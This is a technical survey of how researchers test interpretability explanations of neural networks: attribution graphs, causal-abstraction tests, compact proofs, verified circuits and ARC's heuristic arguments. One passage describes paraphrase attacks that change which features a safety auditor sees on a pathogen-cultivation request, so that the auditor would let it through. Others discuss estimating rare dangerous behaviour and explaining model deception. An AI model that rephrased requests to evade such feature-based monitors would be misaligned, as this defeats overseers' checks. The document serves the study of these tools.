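For the Dallas prompt, the hypothesis came from an attribution graph. To build such a graph, Ameisen and colleagues first train the cross-layer transcoder on which their replacement model is based. If $a^{\ell'}$ are the feature activations at layer $\ell'$ and $y^{\ell}$ is the original MLP's output at layer $\ell$, the reconstruction and its error are

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell' \to \ell}_{\text{dec}}\, a^{\ell'} \qquad\qquad e^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$$

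The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7 percent.

For each prompt, they then add the errors back in and fix the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The result is a local replacement model, which gives exactly the same output as Claude on that prompt. It also makes the direct effects between features linear, so the input to a feature $t$ is a sum over earlier nodes $s$:

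$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Each term in the sum is an arrow in the graph. The errors are also nodes. They have arrows to later features but none leading into them, and nobody can interpret them, so an explanation traced back to an error node can't be traced any further.

Exact agreement on one prompt is weak evidence about the method inside the network. Adding 2 and 2 gives the same result as multiplying them, and the results differ only when one of the numbers changes. The agreement is also inexact without the error terms. The 50 percent match for the 18-layer test model was measured on prompts that the original model answered correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence, which excluded the easiest predictions.

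Lindsey and colleagues therefore tested the Dallas graph on Claude itself. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring anything, then inhibited one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and Claude named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", Claude completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

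For the swap that led Claude to answer "Sacramento", the researchers needed features that represent another state. They found these by replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt, which gave a graph with "California" in place of "Texas". They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones. They tried the same with other places. The swaps that needed a stronger intervention were ones where the new place wasn't a US state.

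A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain the answer "Sacramento", because the prompt still contained the word "Dallas". The inhibition results are evidence that the California features don't promote "Sacramento" for every question, since Claude needed the "say a capital" features to name a capital at all.

Some of the other measurements are weaker evidence. A transcoder feature writes to many layers, so the experimenters hold the activations up to a chosen layer at their altered values and let the model run freely only from there. Any direct effect measured before that layer agrees with the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues say they usually try several layers and report the one with the largest effect. This makes it easier to find some effect, though it wouldn't obviously make "Sacramento"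 more likely than any other wrong answer.

The results for arithmetic are less clear. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph shows one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, because 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. The first experiment alone would have looked like a striking confirmation. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the 98, although they find the interventions as a whole largely consistent with the graph.

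### How much the graphs capture

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even they capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

One reason is that the graphs take the attention patterns as given. Claude answers B when asked which year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traces this answer to a feature that is active on the correct option, but doesn't show how Claude recognised 1945 as correct, because that happened through attention. In another case, someone used scrambled spelling to ask for malware, and Claude refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from.

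Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the graphs predict interventions in general. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the real model. They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (identical directions would give 1). But the differences grew considerably from layer to layer, and predictions many layers ahead were much worse, so a long chain of arrows is less certain than any single arrow in it. Anthropic released software with *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) that lets other researchers run such tests on open-weight models.

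### Requiring every step to match

An intervention that changes the output as predicted still doesn't show that all the internal values match the explanation. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, propose four axioms that cover both. They divide the network into stages and the explanation into the same number of steps. Let $x_i$ be the network's activations after stage $i$, and $s_i$ the state that the explanation has reached after step $i$. A function $\alpha_i$ reads a state from the activations, and a function $\gamma_i$ turns a state back into activations. Finally, $g_i$ is the explanation's $i$-th step, and $F_i$ is everything the network does after stage $i$. Each axiom must hold for at least a share $1 - \varepsilon$ of inputs:

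| Axiom | Condition |
|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | $\alpha_i(x_i) = s_i$ |
| Component equivalence | $\alpha_i(x_i) = g_i(\alpha_{i-1}(x_{i-1}))$ |
| Prefix replaceability | $F_i(\gamma_i(s_i))$ = the network's output |
| Component replaceability | $F_i(\gamma_i(g_i(\alpha_{i-1}(x_{i-1}))))$ = the network's output |

The equivalence axioms compare internal states. For the Dallas prompt, they would require $\alpha$ to map Claude's activations to "Texas". The replaceability axioms would require that writing a standard version of "Texas" into the network still produces "Austin". The component axioms test each step on its own, starting from the network's real state just before it. The prefix axioms start from the input, so errors in early steps carry over into later ones. According to Palumbo and colleagues, earlier evaluations often left out the prefix axioms, and interchange intervention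 accuracy doesn't directly test whether internal states are equivalent.

They tested the axioms on a two-layer transformer they had trained on a logic problem called 2-SAT. A formula such as (a or b) and (b or not c) is satisfiable if some choice of true and false values makes every bracket true. Their formulas had ten brackets and up to five variables, and the model classified 99.76 percent of test formulas correctly. In their explanation, the first layer collects the contents of each bracket in one place. The second layer has 34 relevant neurons, which respond to formulas that are true under particular assignments of values. Five variables have only 32 possible assignments, few enough for the model to check them all. If any of the 34 neurons is strongly active, the model outputs "satisfiable".

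The first layer matched the explanation on every formula in the test set when "a or b" counted as the same as "b or a". When the order had to match too, the error rate $\varepsilon$ was 85 percent. Palumbo and colleagues reasonably ignore the order, since it makes no difference to the logic and little to the second layer. But replacing the first layer with its explanation changed the final answer for 4.2 percent of formulas. The explanation correctly described what a reader could extract from this layer but left out something the rest of the network used.

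Two explanations of the neurons were compared. In the simpler one, a neuron is active if at least one assignment from a certain list makes the formula true. The other uses decision trees, which can also express that an assignment makes a neuron less active.

| Error rate | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| The neurons' states don't match the explanation | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Substituting the explanation changes the output | 0.3% | 1.3% |

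Someone who looked only at outputs would choose the simple lists, even though they describe the neurons less accurately than the decision trees do. The trees aren't very accurate either, since they mispredict at least one of the 34 neurons on almost a fifth of the formulas. The axioms set no limit on $\varepsilon$, so readers have to judge whether that is close enough. The low error rates for the output also depended on amplifying the active neurons. When Palumbo and colleagues wrote the explanation's states back into the network, they set each active neuron to 2, well above their 0.5 threshold for counting a neuron as active. Without this amplification, the output changed for 24.9 percent of formulas with the decision trees and 13.5 percent with the simple lists. All of these rates are estimates from sampled formulas, not guarantees for every possible formula.

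In the other case Palumbo and colleagues studied, the result depended on how they defined a match. Nanda and colleagues had explained in 2023 how a small transformer adds two numbers modulo 113, which means finding the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The network turns the numbers into sines and cosines at five frequencies and combines them with trigonometric identities. These intermediate values are continuous, so an exact match can't be expected. When Palumbo and colleagues counted two intermediate states as equal if they had identical effects on everything downstream, the explanation matched perfectly on the test set. When they rounded the values to one decimal place, the error rate for the middle step was 100 percent. Judging states by their downstream effects makes the internal test much more like a test of the output, a trade-off they acknowledge.

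### Many explanations for one small network

Different explanations of the same network can pass such tests equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for competing explanations in a network so small that they could list all of its circuits. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, a function that is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One can compute XOR as "a or b, but not both", as "a without b, or b without a", or in many other, more complicated ways.

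They first removed parts of the network and found 85 different circuits that still computed XOR. Then they looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates consistent with the activations. They found about 536 per circuit on average, or more than 45,000 explanations in all. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could implement them. This produced 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

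These counts include some harmless cases. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. But a network can hold the same value in two places, as in the example where $A$ and $B$ both copied the input, so two explanations can place the value differently and both be right about where it is. Two different algorithms that both pass perfectly are harder to dismiss, because they give different accounts of what the network computes on the way to the answer.

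XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise that the researchers added, which leaves few cases for telling rival explanations apart. The evidence is mixed on whether larger networks trained on richer tasks have fewer rival explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five without making the task harder, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. When they kept the network size fixed and trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number fell, up to about four gates. A larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues accept that these results do not show what happens in a language model, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at that scale should have to show why.

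As with $A$ and $B$, choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle which one is correct, but it can remove unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* reports that two published language-model circuits could each lose 20 percent of their connections with little effect on how well they approximated the model.

### Maps that solve the task themselves

Sutter and colleagues found a more basic problem in the definition of causal abstraction. They proved that if the alignment map $\phi$ can be any reversible function, any algorithm is a causal abstraction of any network under fairly weak assumptions.

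Roughly, if every input produces a different activation, the activation contains enough information to recover the input. A sufficiently complex $\phi$ can therefore do this, run the proposed algorithm on the input, and store each variable's value in its own coordinate. After the experimenter swaps one of these values, $\phi^{-1}$ only has to produce an activation from which the network will give the answer that the algorithm predicts. Such an activation exists if the rest of the network can produce every answer. In that case $\phi$ carries out the algorithm, and a perfect score gives no information about how the network normally works.

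This also happens in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested language models on completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". With a nonlinear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 percent on randomly initialised models. They also matched the algorithm to the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task.

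The axioms of Palumbo and colleagues face a similar objection because they don't limit how complex $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ may be. An $\alpha$ that recovered the input and ran the explanation itself would always find the expected state. The 2-SAT study avoids this because its functions are simple. For example, $\alpha$ reads a bracket by comparing the activation with a stored example of every possible bracket and picking the most similar one.

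One remedy is to allow only linear maps, which are too simple to run the algorithm themselves. Sutter and colleagues agree that their result doesn't apply to linear maps, but they cite growing evidence that networks encode some concepts nonlinearly, and a linear map could miss those concepts. They see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be, and call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

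Their experiments suggest a partial solution. As training went on, simpler maps were enough to reach a perfect score. A high score with a simple map on a trained network is therefore informative if the same kind of map fails on a random network. The random-weight tests for saliency maps and probes rely on a similar comparison. Researchers would have to report the map's complexity along with the score.

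New inputs expose a map that has only memorised the examples used to fit it, but a map that has learned the algorithm itself will still pass. They are more useful for telling rival algorithms apart, provided that researchers choose inputs and interventions for which the algorithms give different answers. In the crossword problem, a source with four crosswords and six sudokus would have been a poor choice. Its crosswords take 40 minutes and its total is 70, so a network that copied the total would give its usual answer, as would one that ignored the activation.

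Some rival explanations may make the same predictions under every intervention that anyone can carry out. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Engineers who only want to predict or change a network's behaviour can use whichever explanation is more convenient. If someone claims that the network computes "a or b" first, a perfect score doesn't establish this, because an explanation without that step may also score perfectly.

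## Proving the steps of a circuit explanation

A proof covers every input in a stated set, including those nobody has tried, while an intervention experiment covers only the inputs that somebody ran. For example, a proof that a network names the right capital for every city on a list would rule out exceptions on that list, but an experiment on half the cities would leave the other half untested.

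The simplest proof is to run the network on every input. This requires no understanding of the network, but it is impossible for all but the shortest prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ prompts of ten tokens, roughly the length of the Dallas prompt. A correct explanation of the network can make most of those runs unnecessary.

### Proving that a model finds the largest number

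Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a method in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. The researchers could run all $64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$ possible inputs, which let them compare each proof with the model's true accuracy. On average, the models were right on 99.92 percent of inputs.

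The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Attention grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1, so 50 gets roughly 12 times as much attention as 48. The order of the numbers has little effect.

The theorems all have the same form. If $M(t)$ is the model's output on an input $t$ drawn at random from the full set, then

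$$P\big(M(t) = \max(t)\big) \ge b$$

To find $b$, the researchers write a program that reads the model's weights and returns a number. They prove once that, for any model of this design, the program never returns more than the true accuracy. Running it on a particular model completes the proof for that model, and the length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the run. They compared 102 such strategies, including these:

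| Strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Also take worst cases of the components separately | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same, without a correction for what the components share | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The second strategy works because an attention head outputs a weighted average. Roughly, if the model is right on simple inputs such as (10, 10, 50, 30) and (20, 20, 50, 30), it must also be right on the mixture (10, 20, 50, 30). The proof takes about four million times fewer operations than running the model on every input and loses less than five percentage points.

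The third strategy saves more work but loses more accuracy. Suppose one component adds 5 to the right answer's lead and another subtracts 3 when the last number is even, and each adds 1 when it is odd. The lead is always 2. But a proof that takes each component's worst case separately gets 1 − 3 = −2, as if the last number could be odd and even at once. The correction moves everything that depends on the last number into one component before taking the worst cases. It would restore the lead of 2 in this example, and it doubled the accuracy that the proof could establish in the real models.

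Gross and colleagues measured understanding by counting how many numbers one would still need to describe the model's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure held. Fewer numbers meant more understanding. Running the model on every input leaves about $2^{30}$, because the model gives 64 scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs. The second strategy leaves $2^{14}$, and the shorter ones $2^{12}$ or $2^{13}$. Shorter proofs therefore tended to use more understanding and to prove less.

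How much the proofs established depended partly on how faithful the explanation was. Some proof strategies assume that attention depends only on the size of the number attended to, which is closer to the truth in some of the 151 models than in others. Proofs of the same length established a higher accuracy for models that fit this assumption better, but even in the clearest case the fit accounted for only about 41 percent of the variation between models.

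These theorems are about the model's outputs. Running the model on every input proves its exact accuracy without explaining how it works, so the evidence for an explanation is that a short proof based on it still gives a good bound. This partly answers Sutter and colleagues' objection that a complex enough map can carry out the algorithm itself, because the proof would have to include the map's operations, and each one would add to the proof's length. But 70 percent is a weak bound for a model that is right 99.92 percent of the time. Gross and colleagues also couldn't shorten the part of the proof about copying, and they say they learned nothing qualitatively new about the models from the proofs.

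### Small errors that accumulate

An experimenter who ablates part of a model chooses what replaces it, but a proof has to hold whatever the unexplained part does, so it must cover the worst case. With many small errors, the resulting bound is very pessimistic. A hundred independent errors of 0.1, each equally likely to be positive or negative, typically add up to about 1, but a proof based only on their size has to allow for 10.

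Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even with a one-layer model. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and one simple pattern describes the product almost perfectly. When the researchers simplified each matrix first and assumed the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof established nothing useful. They could avoid this by multiplying out the full matrices, but the shorter proof was meant to save that work.

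The bound also depends heavily on how a proof handles errors that the explanation doesn't account for. One strategy proved an accuracy of 63 percent when it bounded these errors carefully, but only 0.00034 percent, or about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs, when it used a cruder method. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up across a network's layers. If so, bounding them would remain difficult even after researchers had understood all the structure in the network.

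*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) later extended the method to networks with MLPs. It examined small networks that add two numbers and take the remainder. Earlier accounts of these networks had described what the MLP computes but not how. The paper's explanation is that the MLP performs numerical integration, which approximates the area under a curve by adding up many small pieces. A formal proof supports this explanation.

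*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used proofs to test an explanation of networks that learn to combine operations, such as two ways of reordering a set of objects. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) recount in *Evaluating Explanations* that two earlier studies had proposed contradictory mechanisms for these networks. The 2024 paper proposed a new mechanism, and proofs based on it gave good bounds for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the networks for which the proofs failed turned out not to fit the explanation, so the failures helped show where it didn't apply. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs promising because such proofs take account of many of the qualities that philosophers of science look for in an explanation.

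### Circuits with guarantees

A different use of proof is to make it part of the search for a circuit. Most methods remove parts of a network as long as the outputs on some sample inputs stay close to the original. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, require the outputs to stay close on every input in a continuous region, such as all the images that differ from a given photograph by at most a small amount per pixel. If $f_G$ is the full network, $f_C$ the circuit and $Z$ the region, the condition is

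$$\|f_C(z) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } z \in Z$$

To check the condition, the method places the network and the circuit side by side and feeds both the same input. A program called a verifier treats the pair as one large network and calculates limits on how far the two outputs can differ for any input in the region. The search removes a part only if the verifier can still certify the condition.

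In tests on four image tasks, only 9.5 to 46.5 percent of the circuits from the ordinary search satisfied the condition throughout the region, depending on the task. All the circuits from the new search satisfy it by construction, and they are only slightly larger. For handwritten digits, the average circuit had 16 neurons instead of 13. The new search took about ten minutes instead of a third of a second.

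A second guarantee is that the circuit keeps giving nearly the same output whatever values the removed parts take, within the range they can reach on the chosen inputs. This addresses the complaint that a circuit's score depends on the ablation method. Circuits found by setting removed parts to zero or to their average met this stricter condition in 33 to 63 percent of cases.

Smaller circuits are usually easier to understand, but Hadad and colleagues show that "minimal" can mean several things. In their example, a network has inputs $a$ and $b$ and six parts:

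| Part | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computes | $b$ | $a$ | $a$ | $a$ XOR $b$ | $a$ XOR $b$ | 0 |

The output is the XOR of all six, which equals $b$ because the repeated parts cancel out. The circuit of parts 1, 2 and 3 also gives $b$. Removing any one of them breaks it, so each looks necessary, but the circuit still gives $b$ if parts 2 and 3 are removed together. The circuit of parts 2 and 4 gives $b$ too, and removing either part or both breaks it, yet part 1 alone gives $b$. Someone who found either of the larger circuits could therefore correctly report that every part was needed and still miss the simplest explanation.

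Hadad and colleagues prove that, if adding parts to a working circuit never breaks it, a simple search always ends with a circuit from which no group of parts can be removed without breaking it. The example lacks this property, because adding part 2 to part 1 changes the output. Requiring both guarantees at once ensures the property, provided the two regions meet certain conditions. Even then, the certificate establishes only that 16 neurons are enough to reproduce the output. Showing what any of them does would take further claims, each with its own evidence.

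### A quote-closing circuit in a rebuilt model

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, verified a circuit in a language model the size of GPT-2, which has 144 attention heads. The task is to decide whether the next token should be a single or a double quotation mark, to match the one that opened the quotation. A similar task is to choose between two kinds of closing bracket. Both seem to require finding the opening mark and copying its type.

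Somani first looked for circuits in the trained model and tested each on fresh prompts. One bracket circuit was right on every prompt used in the search and on 247 of 256 new ones. A search with more prompts produced a circuit that got 255 of 256 right. A third bracket circuit got all 512 new prompts right, but it had 340 connections and included all 144 heads. For quotation marks, a circuit with 17 connections got 511 of 512 right. Because the two tasks are so similar, Somani concludes that the difference in size comes from how the network distributes the two behaviours.

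Somani then rebuilt part of the model, starting from a version whose attention and neurons use simpler formulas than GPT-2's. Somani removed its normalisation layers, which rescale the activations, with almost no loss in performance, and then replaced two attention heads with short programs that use the tokens and their positions to determine where to attend.

Retraining the whole model around these programs produced the right answers, but the model gave the same answers when Somani removed the programs, so it had another route. Even before any retraining, the model got 1,256 of 1,280 answers right without the two original heads. Somani therefore froze everything except the weights through which the programs write their results, so that training couldn't create a new way around them. One of the two programs was unnecessary for the quote circuit, which left three connections: from the embedding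 to the first MLP, from there to the remaining program, and from the program to the scores for the two quotation marks.

For all 1,280 prompts on a fixed list, the verifier proved that this circuit chooses the right mark and that irrelevant changes to the text don't affect the choice. It also proved that each connection is necessary for half of the prompts. With only 1,280 prompts, running each one would have been enough to check most of this. The fourth property goes further, because it concerns every small change to the circuit's final activations. If $m$ is the lead of the right mark over the wrong one, and $u_{\text{right}}$ and $u_{\text{wrong}}$ are the weights that turn the activations into the two scores, then no change of up to $\varepsilon$ in each activation can reverse the choice as long as

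$$m > \varepsilon\,\|u_{\text{right}} - u_{\text{wrong}}\|_1$$

The right-hand side is the most that such changes can subtract from the lead. One comparison per prompt therefore covers infinitely many cases, and the condition held for every prompt at $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The whole verification took 67 seconds using exact fractions.

The proof is sound, but it applies to a model that Somani changed until the explanation fitted. Somani acknowledges that it doesn't show that the original model's attention worked like the program, and that the rebuilt model still contains the other route. The proof also doesn't cover prompts outside the list, where a solver has already found a counterexample.

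Somani also used a solver to test explanations without changing the model. A short program matched a quote-tracking circuit on every example in a dataset. The solver then searched a larger set of short sequences for cases where the program disagreed with a small network that imitated the circuit. It found that they disagreed on a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks. Without the solver, an experimenter could have found this case by luck.

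### How far a replacement model can be from the original

Most published circuits for language models use a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, so a proof about the circuit establishes little about the original network unless someone also bounds the difference between them. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives the first such bounds for language models.

The opening example is an attack. A safety auditor reads the features that are active on a sentence about cultivating a pathogen, and would block the request. After a small change of wording, the same model's leading features are about workplace culture, and the auditor would let the request through.

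They looked for paraphrases with this effect in five families of open models, and compared the 20 most active features before and after paraphrasing. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of 20 share $s$ features, the index equals $s/(40-s)$.

When the researchers replaced a single word with a dictionary synonym, the index in the worst layer ranged from 0.27 to 0.70, or roughly 9 to 17 shared features. When a language model rephrased the sentence, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.38, or roughly 2 to 11 shared features. GPT-2's sparse autoencoder was the least stable of those tested, and its transcoder was the most stable.

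An attack finds one bad paraphrase and can't show that there isn't a worse one. For a guarantee, Ladner and Althoff enclose the activations that paraphrases produce in a continuous region $H$ and ask a verifier for a number $\delta$ such that

$$\|\text{MLP}(h) - \text{TC}(h)\|_\infty \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in H$$

The norm is the largest difference in any single coordinate. For a sparse autoencoder, the activation $h$ replaces the MLP's output. The verifier gives an upper bound on the smallest possible $\delta$, and attacks give a lower bound. In GPT-2, both bounds rose in later layers, so the growing gap isn't just a result of the verifier's upper bound being too loose.

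The certified region comes from activations sampled at one layer. Certifying the whole model would require showing that every possible output of one block falls within the region certified for the next, much as each step of a written argument has to establish what the next step assumes. At layer 6 of GPT-2, the certified region is still about five times too small for this.

Ladner and Althoff then retrained GPT-2's layer-6 autoencoder to keep the gap small throughout the region. The certified limit on the gap fell by about 90 percent, and the autoencoder also used fewer features at a time. Even so, they could prove survival under every paraphrase in the region for only two or three of the top 20 features. This is a lower bound, so more may survive.

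It isn't obvious that the features should stay the same when a word is replaced with a dictionary synonym, because the synonym can change what the sentence means, and a faithful replacement model should then change too. Ladner and Althoff found that GPT-2 itself predicted a different next token for 21 percent of the paraphrases that changed a single word. They think this fragility is a reasonable explanation for the poor result after retraining. They also point out that stable features wouldn't prove faithfulness, since a replacement model that always showed the same harmless features would be perfectly stable but give an auditor no useful information.

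### Why finding and checking circuits is hard

These proofs cover small networks, single layers or short lists of prompts, and there are mathematical reasons to expect larger cases to be difficult. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) summarises what is known about how hard provable explanations are to compute. Deciding whether a network has a given property on every input in a region is NP-hard. A counterexample is quick to check, but no known method finds one, or rules one out, quickly in every case.

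Finding the smallest explanation is harder still. Refaeli and colleagues study explanations made of input features, where a set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. Finding the smallest sufficient set means searching over sets and checking each candidate against all possible values of the remaining features. For general networks, this can require a number of verifier runs that grows exponentially with the number of features, and each run solves an NP-hard problem.

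Finding the smallest certified circuit requires a similar double search over parts of the network. A model with 144 attention heads has $2^{144}$, or about $2 \times 10^{43}$, possible sets of heads. Hadad and colleagues avoid most of this search by accepting weaker kinds of minimality. Trying to remove each head once takes 144 verifier runs, and repeating this until no single head can be removed may take on the order of 20,000. A binary search needs about eight runs but guarantees only that the circuit contains at least one necessary part.

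The difficulty of finding the smallest explanation depends greatly on how a model's parts interact. In a neural additive model, a separate small network processes each input feature and the model adds up the results, so the number of verifier runs needed grows only in proportion to the number of features. But Refaeli and colleagues prove that the problem is as hard as for general networks once the small networks can each take a few features together. They regain efficiency if few of these groups overlap, or if the proof may let a shared feature take a different value in each small network. The second option, like letting a number be odd in one component and even in another, makes the proof easier to find but may make the explanation larger than necessary.

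All these results concern the worst case. They rule out a method that is guaranteed to be fast on every network, but verifiers do succeed on many real networks, and researchers still have to find out which ones are easy to verify.

### Estimates that assume independence

Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case proofs with arguments about typical cases. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded their project, has pursued this idea under the name "heuristic arguments". Anyone making such an argument assumes that quantities are independent until someone points out a structure that connects them.

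Suppose a model produces a harmful output only if two internal checks both fail, and an analysis of the weights suggests that each fails on one input in 1,000. If the checks have no known connection, we would estimate that the harmful output occurs on one input in a million. If someone then notices that both checks rely on the same feature and always fail together, the estimate rises to one in 1,000. Such an estimate may be wrong, but further evidence can correct it. A proof would have had to allow for a rate of one in 1,000 from the start.

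Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* contrasts this with ordinary testing, which assumes that unseen cases resemble the ones already seen. Its example is whether numbers up to $2^{30}$ more often have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Score each number +1 for even and −1 for odd, and estimate the average. Of the numbers from 1 to 8, three score +1 and five score −1 (8 = 2 × 2 × 2 counts as three factors). Someone who treated these eight as a representative sample would estimate an average of

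$$\frac{3-5}{8} = -0.25$$

A heuristic argument starts by presuming that even and odd are equally common, and that one number's score reveals nothing about another's. The eight known scores then count only for themselves, so the estimate is

$$\frac{3-5}{2^{30}} \approx -0.000000002$$

Both presumptions could have been false. Mathematicians have proved the first, and according to the post, the second would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. Strictly, the hypothesis implies only that the total is about as small as it would be under independence, but that is enough for this estimate.

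The aim is to use a model's weights to estimate how often it will do something dangerous, even if it never does so in testing. ARC has succeeded for untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) considers networks with random weights and $n$ neurons per layer. To estimate the average output to within $\varepsilon$, sampling takes time proportional to $n^2/\varepsilon^2$, and the new method takes at most about $n/\varepsilon^2$. The method describes the spread of activations in one layer by a few statistics, starting from a bell curve, and calculates how the next layer changes them, without running the network on any input.

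*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports that the method sometimes matched sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. It could also sometimes estimate the probability of an event a hundred times too rare for sampling to detect, with an error below 30 percent. But the method relies on random weights. Training introduces structure, and the method would need "advice" about which structure to track. According to ARC's overview, its researchers don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this. They also suspect that structure could be as hard to find in finished weights as in deliberately scrambled code, so they plan to record it during training.

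In *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post, ARC's executive director estimates that the organisation has about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI overtakes its researchers. The director thinks everything a trained network does very likely has an explanation, but puts the chance that finding the explanation is about as easy as training the network below 50 percent.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, raises further problems in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. Some facts have no deeper explanation that a network could contain. For example, "Obama" often follows "Barack" in its training text, and an explanation has to take this as given. But an explanation that may assume such regularities could also assume that the model always behaves well, which is the claim that needs explaining. Matolcsi also doubts that a method could explain deception, which may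 contribute nothing to the model's performance, without wasting effort on countless other details irrelevant to performance.

A researcher who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that an explanation should take only facts about the data as given, and should prefer simple ones. For example, the fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, while the claim that "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model. Everything the network computes from those facts would need an explanation. The researcher also replied that people wouldn't choose what to explain. They would build a single explanation during training, with roughly as many parameters as the network, and use it to answer whatever questions came up later. For a large model, that could mean a trillion numbers, which nobody could read. There would also be few or no observed cases of the rare failures the explanation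 is meant to predict, so its estimates would be hard to check.

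## Why computation spread across a network resists division into steps

A trillion numbers that nobody can read are a long way from the four checks that the Dallas question seemed to call for. Pessimists about explaining large networks blame the way networks compute, and their argument goes roughly like this:

1. To check an explanation step by step, someone has to isolate each step from the rest of the computation.
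2. Trained networks spread each step over many parts and use each part for many steps.
3. The methods that researchers now have for separating the steps leave a remainder, and the remainder affects the output.
4. So many behaviours have no short, complete chain of steps that anyone can check.

The premises support only the weaker conclusion that nobody can produce such a chain with today's methods. To show that no chain exists, one would have to rule out every future way of separating the steps.

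Researchers can isolate a step even if it is spread across a network, just as a thermometer can measure the temperature of a gas even though it depends on all of the molecules. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped Texas for California in Claude, they changed whole groups of features, and the test worked. Isolating a step depends on being able to change it without changing something else, which becomes difficult when the same parts serve several purposes.

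### Three features in a plane

Single neurons in a network often respond to several unrelated features. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Anthropic, 2022) explores this idea. The extra features fit only if their directions overlap a little.

The smallest example has three features and two dimensions. Each feature gets an arrow of length 1 in a plane, at 120 degrees to the other two:

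$$v_1 = (1,\ 0) \qquad v_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right) \qquad v_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

The activation $x$ is the sum of the arrows for whichever features are active. To read feature $j$, the next layer takes the dot product with that feature's arrow and turns negative results into zero:

$$r_j = \max(0,\ v_j \cdot x)$$

An arrow's dot product with itself is 1, and its dot product with either of the others is −0.5. That gives these readings:

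| Active features | Reading of 1 | Reading of 2 | Reading of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Checking the features one at a time gives a perfect result for all three. When two are active, the readout for each is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, the same as the readout for feature 1 if it were active alone at half strength. When all three are active, the arrows cancel, and the activation is the same as if no features were active.

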